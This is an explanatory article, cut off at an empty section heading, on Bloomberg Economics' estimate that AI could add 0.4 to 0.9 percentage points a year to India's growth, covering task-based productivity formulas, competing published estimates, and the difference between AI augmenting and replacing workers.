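# Bloomberg Economics' estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to India's growth

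## What did Bloomberg Economics say about AI and India's growth?

In a report on India's economy published on 12 October 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that artificial intelligence (AI) could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. India's growth has averaged roughly 6.5 to 7.5% a year since the early 1990s, excluding the pandemic, according to the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026). The estimated gain would make growth between about a twentieth faster (0.4 points on top of 7.5%) and about a seventh faster (0.9 points on top of 6.5%).

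Bloomberg Economics is the macroeconomic research service of Bloomberg, the American financial data and news company. It has more than 25 economists, according to Bloomberg New Economy's *Our Partners*, and writes for subscribers to the Bloomberg Terminal, a data system that Bloomberg rents to banks and investment firms. The India report came out on the eve of the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, the company's meeting of business leaders and government ministers in New Delhi from 13 to 15 October. Bloomberg New Economy's *A World in Play*, which announced the forum, described India as having an ambitious agenda for economic transformation. The draft schedule in Bloomberg New Economy's *2026 Program* gave Tom Orlik, the chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, ten minutes on the first morning, just before a session on India's place in the world. Orlik spent a decade in China after working at the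 British Treasury, the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund, according to China Institute's *Tom Orlik*.

The research service is for subscribers, so the public knows the India report mostly through the press. Newspapers have quoted its passages on trade word for word, but the AI estimate is known from journalists' paraphrases and an interview Orlik gave at the Forum. The full range of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points comes from one newspaper story, Kumar's *India's Free Trade Agreements Could Boost GDP By $170 Billion By 2035*, which gives it one sentence near the end and does not include the calculation behind it.

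### Percentage points and productivity

Growth here means real growth, which is how much more the economy produced after adjusting for rising prices. A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If growth goes from 6.5% to 7.4%, it has risen by 0.9 percentage points, or almost 14% in relative terms.

Two of the press accounts gave the estimate in per cent instead of percentage points. IANS's *India emerging as ‘major pole’ amid capital shifts, AI evolution* (2026), an Indian news agency's story from the morning of the release, says AI could boost GDP growth "by up to 0.9 per cent annually". Jagran's Hindi story *Free Trade Agreements और AI भारत के नए ग्रोथ इंजन* ("Free trade agreements and AI, India's new growth engines"), which credits IANS for its material, makes the same error. Taken literally, a 0.9 per cent increase would raise a growth rate of 6.5% to only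 6.56%, a change too small to be worth forecasting. Kumar and the newspaper that interviewed Orlik both wrote "percentage points", so the intended unit is clear.

Kumar also reported that the extra growth would come through productivity. Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour worked. GDP equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's workforce grows by 1% in a year and output per worker by 5.5%. GDP then grows by a little over 6.5%. If AI raises the growth of output per worker to 6.4% and the workforce still grows by 1%, GDP growth rises by about 0.9 points. But if employers use AI in place of workers and the workforce stops growing, GDP grows by only 6.4%, slightly less than it would have without AI, even though each remaining worker is more productive.

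### The conditions on the estimate

In the interview, published on 15 October as Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026), Orlik said AI could add as much as 0.9 points, the top of the range, if it mainly helps people keep their jobs and get more done in them. If it replaces workers, he said, productivity may rise while jobs disappear, and the gains would go mostly to business owners and early investors. He gave no growth figure for that case.

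Neither Orlik's answer nor the press accounts support reading the estimate as 0.9 points if AI augments workers and 0.4 if it replaces them. Kumar tied no scenario to either number, and IANS and Jagran left out the 0.4. The lower figure might represent replacement, but it might equally represent slow adoption or smaller time savings on each task. Orlik's description of replacement also doesn't fit a low-growth scenario well, because he was concerned with who loses work and who collects the gains, and he allowed that productivity might rise anyway.

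The newspaper's introduction to the interview says Orlik expects AI to augment India's workforce, but his printed answer is more guarded: "We do not yet know which path will prevail." He thought the choices of businesses and policymakers would help decide it, and observed that Indian policymakers and leaders of the information technology (IT) industry talk about using AI to raise productivity and support employment. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption* reported that Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, did so at the same Forum, where he dismissed fears of widespread job losses. This is fairly weak evidence, because Infosys earns its money by installing technology for other companies, and an executive's stated hopes in October 2026 reveal little about what its clients will do with their staff a few years later.

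Orlik's only comment on method was that his team looks at tasks rather than just occupations. He said AI could support many of a computer programmer's tasks. He expected a larger impact on professional services, while the immediate effect on jobs such as those in agriculture may be limited. Elsewhere in the interview, he named the El Niño weather pattern as a risk to growth because a large share of India's economy remains agricultural. Together, these remarks imply that any early gain for the whole country would have to come disproportionately from office work.

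Asked how long it would take for higher productivity to turn into income and consumption, Orlik said he would think in terms of three to five years for the productivity gains, rather than one or two, because companies have to build AI into their business processes and large software systems. He thought India might be well placed for this work because its IT companies have long experience of fitting new technology into businesses. He added that incomes would rise at the same time as productivity if the gains come from making people more productive in their jobs. The income growth in the newspaper's headline therefore depends on this condition, as do the 0.9 points.

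Counted from the interview, three to five years means late 2029 to late 2031. It is less clear when the boost would end. Kumar and IANS both describe it as annual, but neither gives a first or last year. This is a serious gap, because an extra 0.9 points a year would produce a much larger economy if it lasted fifteen years rather than three. IANS reported that the boost would provide "crucial momentum" toward Prime Minister Narendra Modi's goal of making India a developed economy by 2047. Modi calls this goal Viksit Bharat, or "Developed India", and repeated the phrase in his statement for Bloomberg New Economy's *2026 Forum*. For AI to matter much to a target two decades away, the faster growth would have to last a long time, or the economy would at least have to keep what it had gained.

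The report also gave two warnings about AI, which IANS covered briefly. The first was that infrastructure constraints may limit the gains, though IANS did not specify which constraints Bloomberg meant, such as electricity, data centres or internet connections. The second concerned India's IT services firms, which write, run and integrate software for mostly foreign clients. AI could move these firms up the value chain, into more complex and better-paid work, but automation also threatens the advantage they built their business on, that Indian programmers cost less than Western ones. Moving up the value chain would not necessarily protect employees' jobs, since a firm can do so with fewer people than it has now.

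### The forecasts and the rest of the report

AI was one of several subjects Bloomberg Economics covered. It forecast that India's GDP would grow by 6.9% in calendar year 2026 and 7.4% in 2027, according to Business Standard's *FTAs can add $170 billion to India's GDP by 2035* (2026). It expected inflation to rise from 2.2% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2026 and 5.3% in 2027, and the central bank to raise its main lending rate from 5.25% to 5.75% over the same period.

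The AI estimate is a scenario, and none of the accounts presents it as part of these forecasts. Orlik's interview also suggests that it is separate. The inputs he described for the 6.9% forecast were oil prices, which his team assumed would be around $99 a barrel in the last quarter of 2026, $90 in the next quarter and $80 in the financial year 2027–28. When asked what might push growth above the forecast, he mentioned an accommodation between the United States and Iran and oil at $70, but not AI. The productivity gains from AI are also three to five years off, after the forecast ends. The half-point rise in growth from 6.9% to 7.4% happens to fall within the range for AI, but cheaper oil is a likelier cause. Orlik did not break down the acceleration.

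Trade got more attention in the press than AI did. Bloomberg Economics estimated that the free-trade agreements India already has in force will leave its GDP 1.2% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise be. If agreements with the European Union and New Zealand take effect from 2027, the gain rises to 1.7%, or about $140 billion in 2025 dollars. A deal with the United States would add 0.2 percentage points. Deals with Israel, the Gulf Cooperation Council (a bloc of Arab Gulf states) and the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union would together add another 0.2 points, bringing the total to 2.1%, or about $170 billion. The average US tariff on Indian goods, however, has risen from 2.4% in 2024 to 11.6%. The economists expected the tariffs to cut India's goods exports to the United States by about a fifth by 2035 but to have a negligible effect on GDP, because less than 2% of India's output relies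 on American markets.

The $170 billion estimate covers trade agreements, not AI. Jagran's headline and summary say that trade agreements and AI together would add that sum by 2035, but the body of the article credits the trade agreements alone, as do IANS and Business Standard. The two estimates shouldn't be added together either, because the trade figure is for how much larger GDP will be by a certain year, while the AI figure is for how much faster GDP will grow each year while the effect lasts. On a base of 7% growth, an extra 0.9 points a year would take about two and a half years to lift GDP by 2.1%, and an extra 0.4 points about five and a half. If the AI estimate is anywhere near right and the effect lasts, AI could eventually add more to India's GDP than all the trade deals on the list.

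The report also covered domestic reform. Lower factory costs and moving farm workers into other jobs could magnify the gains from trade, IANS reported. Bloomberg Economics counted 820 million Indians living in urban surroundings, and argued that stronger city government, better infrastructure and land-use planning could turn that density into higher productivity.

The economists were less optimistic about international capital, where AI puts India at a disadvantage. They estimated that capital flows between rival nations are 40% lower than those between allies, and found that investors are concentrating their money on AI and semiconductors. Much of that money goes to the United States. Orlik said in his interview that building American data centres is drawing capital from the rest of the world, and that the prospect of unusually high profits from AI there attracts investors. Investors can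 also lend to the US government for ten years at around 5%, so a road or a power plant in India has to offer a higher return to attract them. Kumar wrote that AI could raise India's growth "despite" this concentration of capital, which leaves open whether the 0.4 to 0.9 points already allow for the investment that India might lose.

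## How do economists turn AI's abilities into a growth figure?

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth start from tasks, and Orlik told Business Standard that his team does too. Several have published their formula and the numbers they put into it. The numbers affect the result much more than the formula does, because economists who used the same formula in 2024 reached estimates that differed by a factor of ten.

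### From tasks to a growth rate

Economists split each occupation into tasks because AI can help with some parts of a job more than others. An accountant might reconcile ledgers, draft letters and calm down a client with an unexpected tax bill. AI can do much of the bookkeeping and writing but is less help with the client. For the United States, economists can use O*NET, a public database that lists the tasks in each job. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, matched 100,000 conversations with Claude to O*NET's tasks and had the model estimate how workers divide their time. By Claude's estimate, programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs, with smaller shares for testing, documentation and meetings.

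Economists then score each task for exposure, which means whether AI could perform it or speed it up. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't be used alone to predict what happens to the worker. Next they estimate how many of the exposed tasks companies could profitably hand over to AI. A camera and an AI model might be able to spot cracked biscuits on a production line, but a small bakery with one inspector may never earn back the cost of installing them.

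Economists then estimate the average saving on tasks where AI is profitable to use, usually from studies that compare workers who have AI with workers who don't. If AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 30%, and labour makes up 60% of the task's cost, the total cost falls by 18%. Finally, they weight these savings by the tasks' share of the economy and spread the total over the years that companies will need to adopt AI.

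Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reduced all this to one multiplication:

*productivity gain ≈ share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks*

The share of GDP in affected tasks is the share exposed to AI multiplied by the fraction of that share where using AI is profitable. The average cost saving is the saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of costs. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a 2024 Nobel laureate, first circulated the paper in 2024.

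The mathematical basis is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an activity accounts for 2% of GDP and its cost falls by a quarter, the theorem implies that the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same people and machines. This works well for small changes, but when costs fall a long way, people change how much they spend on the activity, so its share of GDP doesn't stay at 2%.

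The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Labour productivity normally rises by more than TFP, because companies that can produce more cheaply tend to invest in more equipment for each worker. To convert a TFP gain into a labour productivity gain, economists often divide it by labour's share of income, which is around 0.6. Anthropic's estimate for the United States, for example, is 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity and 1.1 points in TFP.

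*Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives both measures too. It adds likely adoption rates and the links between industries to the basic method, since cheaper accounting also lowers the costs of a steelmaker that buys it. Its main estimates are that, over ten years, AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity range is identical to Bloomberg's range for India, which may be a coincidence. The press accounts don't connect the two or specify which kind of productivity Bloomberg's economists estimated, although labour productivity is the closer match for a figure about GDP growth.

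### Acemoglu's estimate and the reply from Aghion and Bunel

Acemoglu counted 20% of US GDP as coming from tasks exposed to AI, a share he took from a 2023 study of what large language models could do. He assumed that using AI would be profitable in 23% of these tasks, because research on computer vision had found that US firms would profit from automating that share of the relevant visual tasks at the costs of the time. He set the saving on labour at 27%, the average from two early studies, one of call-centre workers and one of professional writing. He put labour's share of costs at 53.5%, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that compares the published inputs.

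Multiplying 20% by 23% gives the share of GDP in affected tasks, 4.6%. Multiplying 27% by 53.5% gives the average cost saving in those tasks, 14.4%. Multiplying these two results gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. That is about one hundredth of the annual growth of a country growing at 7%.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France kept the formula but changed the inputs. They raised the exposed share to 60%, using a study that scored the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. They assumed that half of these tasks would be worth automating, because computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year and, at that rate, half of the suitable vision tasks would be worth automating within a decade. They also raised the saving on labour to 40%, an average that includes a trial in which programmers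 became 55.8% more productive. Acemoglu had left that trial out because its task was too narrowly defined. With a labour share of 57%, the calculation is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, which gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel's case is strongest on profitability. Keeping the profitable share of tasks at 23% for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper, when its price was already falling quickly. Their 60% figure for exposed tasks is weaker and matters more, because it alone triples the estimate. Aghion and Bunel treat this share of tasks as a share of GDP, which assumes that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. That would be a bad assumption for an economy like India's, with many people in farming and a large IT industry.

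They also tried the lowest and highest values they could find for each input, which gave results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Bloomberg's range for India, 0.4 to 0.9 points, falls well within that.

Some estimates don't analyse individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity raised European productivity growth by 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and computers raised American productivity growth by 0.8 points in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London bases his estimate on investment in software, data and other intangible assets. A lecture notice from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, gives his central estimate as up to 1 point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. These methods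 need fewer guesses about what AI can do. But the historical method assumes the size of AI's effect from the start, and Haskel's depends on how much a country invests, which may explain some of the gap between America and Europe.

Acemoglu's forecast has changed little. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June 2026 that Acemoglu expected TFP to rise by roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with companies profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP ending up 1% to 1.5% larger.

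### Newer evidence on the inputs

The studies behind the 27% and 40% savings tested tools from the first years of generative AI. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a trial in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either unaided or with one of 13 language models of different ages. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work. Those with AI finished sooner and so earned 81% more of this base pay per minute, three times the 27% in Acemoglu's calculation. Newer models helped more, with each year of progress cutting task time by about 8%.

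Merali projected that trend forward and estimated that after five years, the midpoint of the decade, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it. Putting this into Acemoglu's formula, with 19.9% of tasks exposed and a labour share of 57%, gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, or thirty times Acemoglu's result.

This is probably too high, for reasons unrelated to the trial itself. Merali assumed that using AI will be profitable for every exposed task because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That ignores the cost of changing how a company works. Merali also treated a 175% rise in productivity as a 175% cost saving, which is impossible because a saving can't exceed 100%. Economists usually handle large changes with logarithms, and the logarithm of this change is about 1.01. With that correction, and with Aghion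 and Bunel's assumption that AI is profitable for half of the exposed tasks, the gain falls from 20% to about 5.7% over ten years, or a little under 0.6 points a year, which is still eight times Acemoglu's figure.

Anthropic estimated time savings from how people use AI. Claude estimated how long each task in the 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and put the typical time saving at about 80%. These estimates may be unreliable because Claude was assessing its own work. When Anthropic checked Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, its estimates ranked the tasks only slightly less accurately than the developers' own estimates did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But this check tested only estimates of how long people take, not of how much time AI saves them.

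Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That estimate includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have raised it to about 5 points. The researchers chose the cut-off that reproduced their earlier result, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

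Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) made the most complete revision so far in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They modelled the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. The table compares their inputs with the two sets from 2024. Their cost savings are in logarithms, so 0.30 means a task becomes 26% cheaper, 0.45 means 36% and 0.80 means 55%. The MIT Stone Center calculated the annual rates for these scenarios.

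| Estimate | GDP in exposed tasks | Share that pays | Saving per task | Labour share | TFP gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.12 |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 2.10 |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial scenario is close to Aghion and Bunel's result with half as many exposed tasks, partly because the gains arrive over six years instead of ten. GDP rises by more than TFP in each scenario, partly because companies invest more. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the GDP increases by 2030 as 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%.

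### A worked example for a country with a large farm sector

All of these inputs describe rich countries, mostly the United States. An example with invented numbers shows how a large farm sector affects the calculation. In the example, farming produces 20% of a country's GDP, industry 30% and services 50%.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Share of its tasks exposed to AI | GDP in exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
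| Farming | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Industry | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Services | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Whole economy | 100% | | 34% |

Suppose using AI is profitable for half of the exposed tasks, so that it affects 17% of GDP. If AI saves 40% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour makes up 60% of their total cost, the average saving is 24% of total cost. The productivity gain is then 17% × 24%, or about 4.1%, which is 0.4 percentage points a year over ten years. The next table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

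| Change to the starting case | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| 25% of farm tasks are exposed, not 5% | 4.6% | just under 0.5 |
| AI saves 60% of labour cost, not 40% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| AI pays for all exposed tasks, not half | 8.2% | 0.8 |
| AI pays for 75% of exposed tasks and saves 60% of labour cost | 9.2% | 0.9 |

Making farm work five times as exposed to AI barely changes the growth estimate, because farming is only a fifth of GDP and the other inputs reduce its contribution further. Raising the estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year requires both more adoption and bigger savings in office work. Even if AI were cost-effective for every exposed task, greater adoption alone would raise the estimate only to 0.8 points.

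The method also weights tasks by their share of GDP, not by how many people do them. If farming employed 45% of this country's workers, industry 25% and services 30%, weighting by those shares would show only 23% of the economy exposed and a gain of 0.3 points a year. GDP shares are the right weights for a GDP estimate, but they give little weight to the many people whose work AI hardly affects.

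Two other changes raise the annual figure without AI doing anything more. If the same 4.1% arrived in four and a half years instead of ten, the boost would be 0.9 points a year but would last less than half as long. If the economist reported labour productivity instead of TFP, the starting case would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 points. Both the period and the measure behind Bloomberg's range are unknown.

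The 5% for farming is a guess, but there are reasons to expect a low figure. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Economic Growth of India* (Mitra, 2025) describes drones that photograph crops to catch disease early and systems that monitor soil moisture, but notes that only about 4% of rural Indian households have a computer. Most farm work is also physical. Robots could do that work, but Korinek and colleagues did not model highly capable ones, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* points out. If capable farm robots became cheap, the table's estimate for farming would be much too low.

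### What happens if AI keeps improving

The method's main weakness is that economists usually fix AI's abilities at one date for a ten-year forecast. Acemoglu used the costs and savings of early tools. Anthropic assumed that AI and people's skill in using it would stay the same for a decade, so it described its result as a possible lower bound.

Such data goes out of date within a year. Anthropic's million conversations date from November 2025. When businesses ran Claude through their own software, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and on roughly 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks of around 3.5 hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A forecast for 2035 based on the 2025 success rates would leave out progress that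 has already happened.

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's abilities rise each year to 2030 rather than staying fixed. This is a better approach, but nobody knows how they will rise, so the results range from 0.12 to 2.10 percentage points a year. Holding AI's abilities fixed gives a more precise number mainly because it leaves out the most uncertain part of the estimate.

The formula also leaves out work that nobody does yet, because it covers only savings on existing tasks. Acemoglu thinks the more valuable kind of AI would let workers do things they could not do before, and he compares this with podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. If AI creates many new tasks of this kind, his estimate is too low.

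Faster research could matter even more. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. After that, output per hour stayed higher but stopped growing faster. A technology that speeds up invention can raise growth for much longer, because each year brings more new ideas than it otherwise would. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year is a temporary boost to growth, like the light bulb's. They left out AI's effect on research, and wrote that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

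Some economists doubt that automated research would raise growth so dramatically, because of "weak links", the tasks that are hard to improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes models in which these tasks limit growth even when machines produce both goods and ideas. An AI might propose a thousand new battery materials in a morning, but someone still has to make and test them. The paper also describes a model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the battery example, how much the bottleneck holds growth back depends on how soon AI and robots can run the tests as well.

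Evidence from early adopters also suggests that averages may understate what is possible. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) that he had found "a small cohort of power users" who automate whole streams of work with AI agents. He argued that the US economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, though he wanted to see several more periods of strong productivity growth before calling it a trend. Power users are unusual, so it is unclear whether ordinary companies will match their 2026 results by 2030.

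### Why savings on tasks may not reach GDP

Trials tend to use tasks that are short and easy to mark. Merali's tasks took about 26 minutes on average, while a consultant's real project can last weeks. In Merali's trial, AI raised total earnings, including bonuses for quality, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. This gap has probably narrowed since, because the participants used text chatbots with limited access to tools, and the agents of late 2026 are built for such multi-step tasks.

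Another of Merali's results is harder to attribute to old technology. Working alone, the strongest models averaged about 5 to 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks. People who worked with those models scored about 4.3, the same as people with weaker ones, because they edited good answers into worse ones. Better models saved them time but didn't improve the quality of their finished work.

Acemoglu objects that easy, well-defined tasks are not typical of the economy. He told Lichtenberg that AI is not yet good at hard tasks, and that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of thinking. Progress in 2026 has weakened his claim about hard tasks, at least in software and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. It has done less to weaken his point about work that depends on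 context and judgement. If nobody can quickly tell whether a legal strategy or a hospital's staffing plan is good, people have to spend time checking it, and Anthropic's 80% saving leaves out any checking done outside the conversation.

In the January 2026 study, researchers tried to correct for some of this. They multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task, which reduced the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for people chatting with Claude and 1.0 for businesses using it through their own software. They then allowed for bottlenecks within jobs. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still spends the same hours in the classroom, so the school doesn't teach more pupils. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At 1, the estimates don't change. At 0.5,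 where tasks depend heavily on one another, the gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points without the correction for failures, and to 0.8 for people chatting with Claude and 0.6 for businesses with it. At 1.5, where workers can shift towards whatever AI speeds up most, the gain rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points without that correction.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for the whole economy, and the growth estimate varies by a factor of three depending on its value. After two reasonable corrections, an 80% time saving becomes 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, which is within the range the OECD study reached by a different calculation. But the correction for success rates uses figures from late 2025, and better models would raise the estimate.

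Similar bottlenecks exist between industries. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively but argue that GDP need not do the same. Double-digit growth would require, among other things, that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap. If the price of legal documents collapses, people may buy a few more and spend the rest of their savings on restaurants, nursing or housing, which AI improves much less. The fast-improving part of the economy then shrinks as a share of GDP, so using the original shares in the formula overstates the gain.

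Ben Moll and Alex Imas, however, are sceptical only about explosive growth. They suggest 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, compared with about 2% now, though they don't call this a forecast. An increase of two or three percentage points would be more than double the top of Bloomberg's range for India.

Companies also have to reorganise before they gain much, which takes time and money that the trials don't measure. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with a long central shaft that drove all the machines. Productivity grew quickly only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, about thirty years after the technology arrived. Software is easier to rearrange than a factory, but a bank that wants AI to approve loans still has to change its records,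 controls and people's jobs.

US statistics don't yet show a clear gain. In early 2026, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just under the long-run average. In March, after seeing signs of AI in revised data, Imas changed his earlier view that the gains were not yet visible, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagreed. Their *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, based mostly on analysis done in June, concluded that AI's effect on productivity was still small, that most firms were using it lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup probably had older causes.

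## Why does it matter whether AI helps workers or replaces them?

Acemoglu's formula gives the same growth figure whether AI helps an accountant or takes her job. In both cases the accounts cost less to produce, and the formula counts the saving as extra output because it assumes that the economy keeps all its workers busy. The accountant can take on more clients if she keeps her job, and the formula assumes that she soon does equally valuable work elsewhere if she loses it. That assumption is doubtful in India, where a large majority of people work informally, often for low pay. Bloomberg Economics' own range depends partly on whether workers move into higher-value roles.

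### An example with 100 workers

A hypothetical company shows how augmentation, where people keep their jobs and produce more, differs from replacement. It has 100 workers who each produce 100 units of output a year, for a total of 10,000. Each worker earns 60 units and the owners keep the other 40, so workers receive 6,000 in total. AI then lets each worker produce 20% more. For simplicity, the example assumes the AI is free.

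If the company can sell the extra output, it keeps everyone and the total rises to 12,000. If it can't, it needs only about 83 people to produce the original 10,000, so it lets 17 go and keeps the others' pay the same. Output per worker inside the company rises by about 20% either way. The effect on the country depends on what the 17 do next. In the table, a better job produces 130 units and pays 78, while informal work produces 30 units, all of which the worker keeps.

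| What happens | Total output | Change | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| All 100 stay, and pay rises with output | 12,000 | +20% | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| 17 leave and find better jobs | 12,210 | +22% | 6,306 | 5,904 |
| 17 leave for low-paid informal work | 10,510 | +5% | 5,490 | 5,020 |
| 17 leave and find no work | 10,000 | 0% | 4,980 | 5,020 |

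Replacement can therefore add slightly more to GDP than augmentation does, but only if the displaced workers' new jobs are highly productive. To match the 12,000 units of the first case, the 17 must produce about 118 units each, up from 100 before AI. If they produced only 100 again, the total would be 11,700. In this example, a higher-value role is therefore one that produces about 118 units or more, although Bloomberg's economists may define such roles differently.

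Total output doesn't fall in any row, because the company still produces as much as before. But when the 17 end up in informal work or no work, workers as a group earn less than they did before AI, while the owners earn about a quarter more. The original company's owners earn the same 5,020 whatever happens to the people who left, so they have little financial reason to care whether those people can find good jobs.

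Augmentation doesn't guarantee that workers gain, either. If all 100 workers stay but the company keeps their pay at 60, the owners receive the whole increase. Orlik's remark that incomes would rise along with productivity assumes that employers share the gains, which they are more likely to do when skilled people are scarce. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* (2026), average wages rise in all of the American scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, but pay for knowledge workers is flat in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, it falls by more than 10% by 2030, even though the economy is 32% larger.

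Whether a company ends up in the first row or one of the others depends heavily on whether its customers want more of what it produces. A payroll department with 5,000 employees to pay prepares 5,000 payslips a month however fast its clerks work, so an AI tool that speeds up their work could eliminate jobs. At a hospital with a long queue, the same tool could raise output by helping staff treat more patients.

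India could also end up worse off than before. If a foreign client cancels its contract with an Indian supplier and uses AI at home instead, India's GDP loses all of that output and gains only what the displaced workers can produce elsewhere. This risk mostly concerns IT services and outsourcing. In the rest of the economy, the employer and the customer are usually both in India, so the table is a fair guide.

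### Goldman Sachs's count of jobs

In July 2026, the American investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated how many non-farm jobs in India AI might assist and how many it might replace. News Arena's *Gen-AI may replace 8-12 pc of India's non-agricultural jobs* (2026) reports that the bank's economists first put the share of non-farm tasks that generative AI could automate at 9–17%, depending on how difficult a task it can handle. The share would be 13–15% if AI could examine financial records, monitor compliance with regulations and analyse trends in data. The best models could already do much of this by late 2026, so the bottom of the range looks out of date.

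The economists then sorted jobs by how much of each one AI could do. If AI could do only a limited part of a job, they expected it to complement the worker by freeing time for more valuable tasks. If it could do a large part, they counted the job as at risk of being replaced. They put jobs made up mainly of physical tasks in a third group, which AI would leave largely unaffected. In finance, for example, an analyst might hand routine modelling to AI and spend more time on strategy, while a back-office employee who does basic compliance checks might have little left to do.

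On this basis, AI could replace workers in 8–12% of non-farm jobs and complement them in 42–48%, leaving 40–50% of jobs largely unaffected. Santanu Sengupta, Goldman's chief India economist, said in August that construction and retail together account for about 40% of the workforce and are less affected for now, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026).

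These percentages depend on the cut-off the economists used to separate jobs AI would help from jobs it would replace. Journalists did not report the cut-off, but wherever it is, some jobs will fall just below it and can pass it as AI improves. A bookkeeper's job that is 40% automatable one year might be 70% automatable two years later, even if the job itself has not changed.

The label "complemented" also describes only what AI can do within a job, not how many people an employer will want to do it. If AI saves each of a bank's analysts a fifth of the working week and there is no more analysis to do, the bank can manage with fewer analysts, and some would lose their jobs even though all of them were in the complemented group.

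Goldman also estimated where jobs would shrink and grow. According to News Arena, the potential losses, as shares of non-farm employment, are about 3% in clerical work, 3% among professionals, 2% in services and sales and 1% among technicians. The potential gains are about 4% in physical occupations, 3% in craft and related trades and 2% among machine operators. Both lists add up to about 9%, which suggests that Goldman assumed displaced workers would find other jobs. If so, the estimate isn't evidence that they will.

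The kind of job workers move into is a bigger problem for the hopeful view. Goldman concluded that AI is "more likely to reallocate labour across occupations" than to cause broad job losses. But a clerk who becomes a construction worker has avoided unemployment without obviously moving into a higher-value role. In the table above, she would probably be closer to the informal row than to the row for better jobs.

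### The World Bank's count

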